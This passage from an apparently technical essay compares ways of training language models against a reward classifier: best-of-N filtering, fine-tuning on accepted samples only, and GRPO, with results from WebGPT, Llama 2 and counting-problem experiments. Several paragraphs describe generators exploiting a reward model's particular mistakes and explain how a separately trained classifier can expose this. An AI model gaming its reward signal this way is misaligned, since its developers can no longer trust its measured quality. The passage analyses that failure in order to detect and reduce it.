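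OpenAI found something similar with a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared best-of-64 selection with reinforcement learning in *WebGPT*, using the same reward model for both. People preferred the selected answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning model's answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than selection alone. They suggested that both methods exploited the same reward model, and that reinforcement learning left less variety to select from.

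In Bhatnagar's experiment, by contrast, picking the best of 16 images raised the fine-tuned model's share of correct images from 68.0% to 77.8%, according to two automatic judges. Selection may have helped because a different model supplied the reward, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence.

Filtering with a separately trained classifier helps because the generator has had no chance to learn that classifier's particular mistakes. It also helps the developer detect problems. If the reward classifier accepts 99% of the output and the separate classifier accepts only 80%, something has probably gone wrong, and a filter that reused the reward classifier would not reveal it.

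Like an ensemble, a second classifier doesn't help with mistakes that both classifiers share, and using different software isn't enough to prevent those. One of Bhatnagar's judges was a vision-language model from a different family than the picker. It passed 34.7% of the picker's wrong choices but only 18.8% of the fine-tuned model's wrong images. Two more vision-language judges showed the same pattern. An object detector passed far fewer wrong images, but it wrongly failed more of the base model's correct images, which made the fine-tuned model look better than it was. The best second classifier would therefore learn from different labels, written under different instructions.

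Another approach is to train the generator for the later selection step. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) compares several such methods, one of which generates a group of answers and rewards only the best. This weakens the incentive to concentrate on one safe answer, but it does less to reduce the number of draws needed.

### Fine-tuning on accepted text only

A middle course between filtering and policy gradients is to sample text from the model, discard what the classifier rejects, and fine-tune on the rest with the ordinary language-model loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this rejection sampling and describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind. Meta used it for the Llama 2 chat models.

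It has no penalty strength to set and no minus sign to get wrong. It also has a simple interpretation. Dividing the policy gradient by the pass rate A gives

∇J / A = Σ [P(s) × C(s) / A] × ∇ ln P(s)

The bracketed term is the probability of s under the current model after filtering, so the right-hand side is the average update on accepted text. The left-hand side is the gradient of ln A. Training on fresh accepted samples therefore raises the logarithm of the pass rate, as *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out.

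How the developer samples training texts affects how much difficult prompts count. If the developer collects one accepted text per prompt, however many draws it takes, a fight scene with a 10% pass rate gets eight times the weight of a calm scene with an 80% pass rate, relative to plain REINFORCE. That extra weight on difficult prompts seems right for a safety classifier. If the developer takes a fixed number of draws per prompt and keeps everything that passes, the calm scene supplies eight times as many training examples as the fight scene.

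The second approach may explain part of a poor result in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which compares this kind of fine-tuning with GRPO on counting problems. Both methods used the same 4-billion-parameter base model, prompts and answer checker. About a third of the prompts in one set were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers came from them.

On 73 prompts that the base model sometimes got right, GRPO did much better than fine-tuning once on accepted answers. The base model solved 67.3% of the test problems, the model fine-tuned once 66.9%, and the GRPO model 77.8%. On two other sets of prompts, where both methods also had the same number of samples, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points. It led even though the simpler method had 27 trial runs to find good settings and GRPO had none.

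Some of GRPO's lead came from fresh samples. When Chaudhry repeated the sampling and fine-tuning three times, using the latest model each time, accuracy rose to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times and also learned from wrong answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) argues more generally for using every sample, because generating text takes a lot of compute and a rejected text still contains information.

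*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found instead that training only on accepted answers was competitive with GRPO and PPO, and that GRPO's main advantage came from skipping prompts on which every answer was wrong. Chaudhry notes that the results are compatible because the method in the earlier paper drew new samples from the current model at every iteration and had about 860,000 problems available. A developer who tries this method should resample often and limit the number of accepted texts per prompt.

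Resampling from the latest model can reduce the variety of its text. If all the accepted text comes from the base model instead, the training target is the filtered distribution, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that the loss penalises the model for leaving any of it out. This protects variety, but a model that can't match the target will still write some rejected text. In Dymetman's three-token example, this training would at best produce the varied model with a 39% pass rate. Resampling can push the pass rate higher, but any acceptable text that the model has stopped writing no longer appears in the training data.

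Neither comparison included a filter using the same amount of compute, but Chaudhry's results suggest how well one would do. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98% of a set of 100 problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. A perfect filter on the base model's attempts would therefore have found correct answers to nearly all the problems, though it would have needed many draws on the harder ones. Such a filter is usually impossible for mathematics, because checking an answer requires already having the correct one. A reward classifier needs only the text, so a developer who can train with it can also filter with it.

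### Do the labels need reinforcement learning?

One objection to this line of work is that it combines two separate ideas, learning from human judgements of a model's output and using reinforcement learning to maximise a score for a whole text. Learning from human judgements could be useful without reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. If a model writes "Sydney, the capital of Australia", a person could mark "Sydney" as the mistake. Training could then lower the probability of that word in that context, without having to work out which word was wrong from a single verdict on the whole text.

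This is still a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward for each word instead of one at the end. It also requires people to mark every new sample, or a model to predict their marks. It works best for mistakes in one place, and less well for a story where a man offers his rival a drink that an earlier sentence described as poisoned, because no single word in it is wrong.

The objection is correct that the labels are useful without reinforcement learning, since both Redwood's filter and fine-tuning on accepted text use them that way. For a developer with a working classifier and a base model whose text usually passes, the filter is the natural first step. The share of drafts it rejects indicates how much computation fine-tuning could save, and the drafts it accepts can serve as the first training set.
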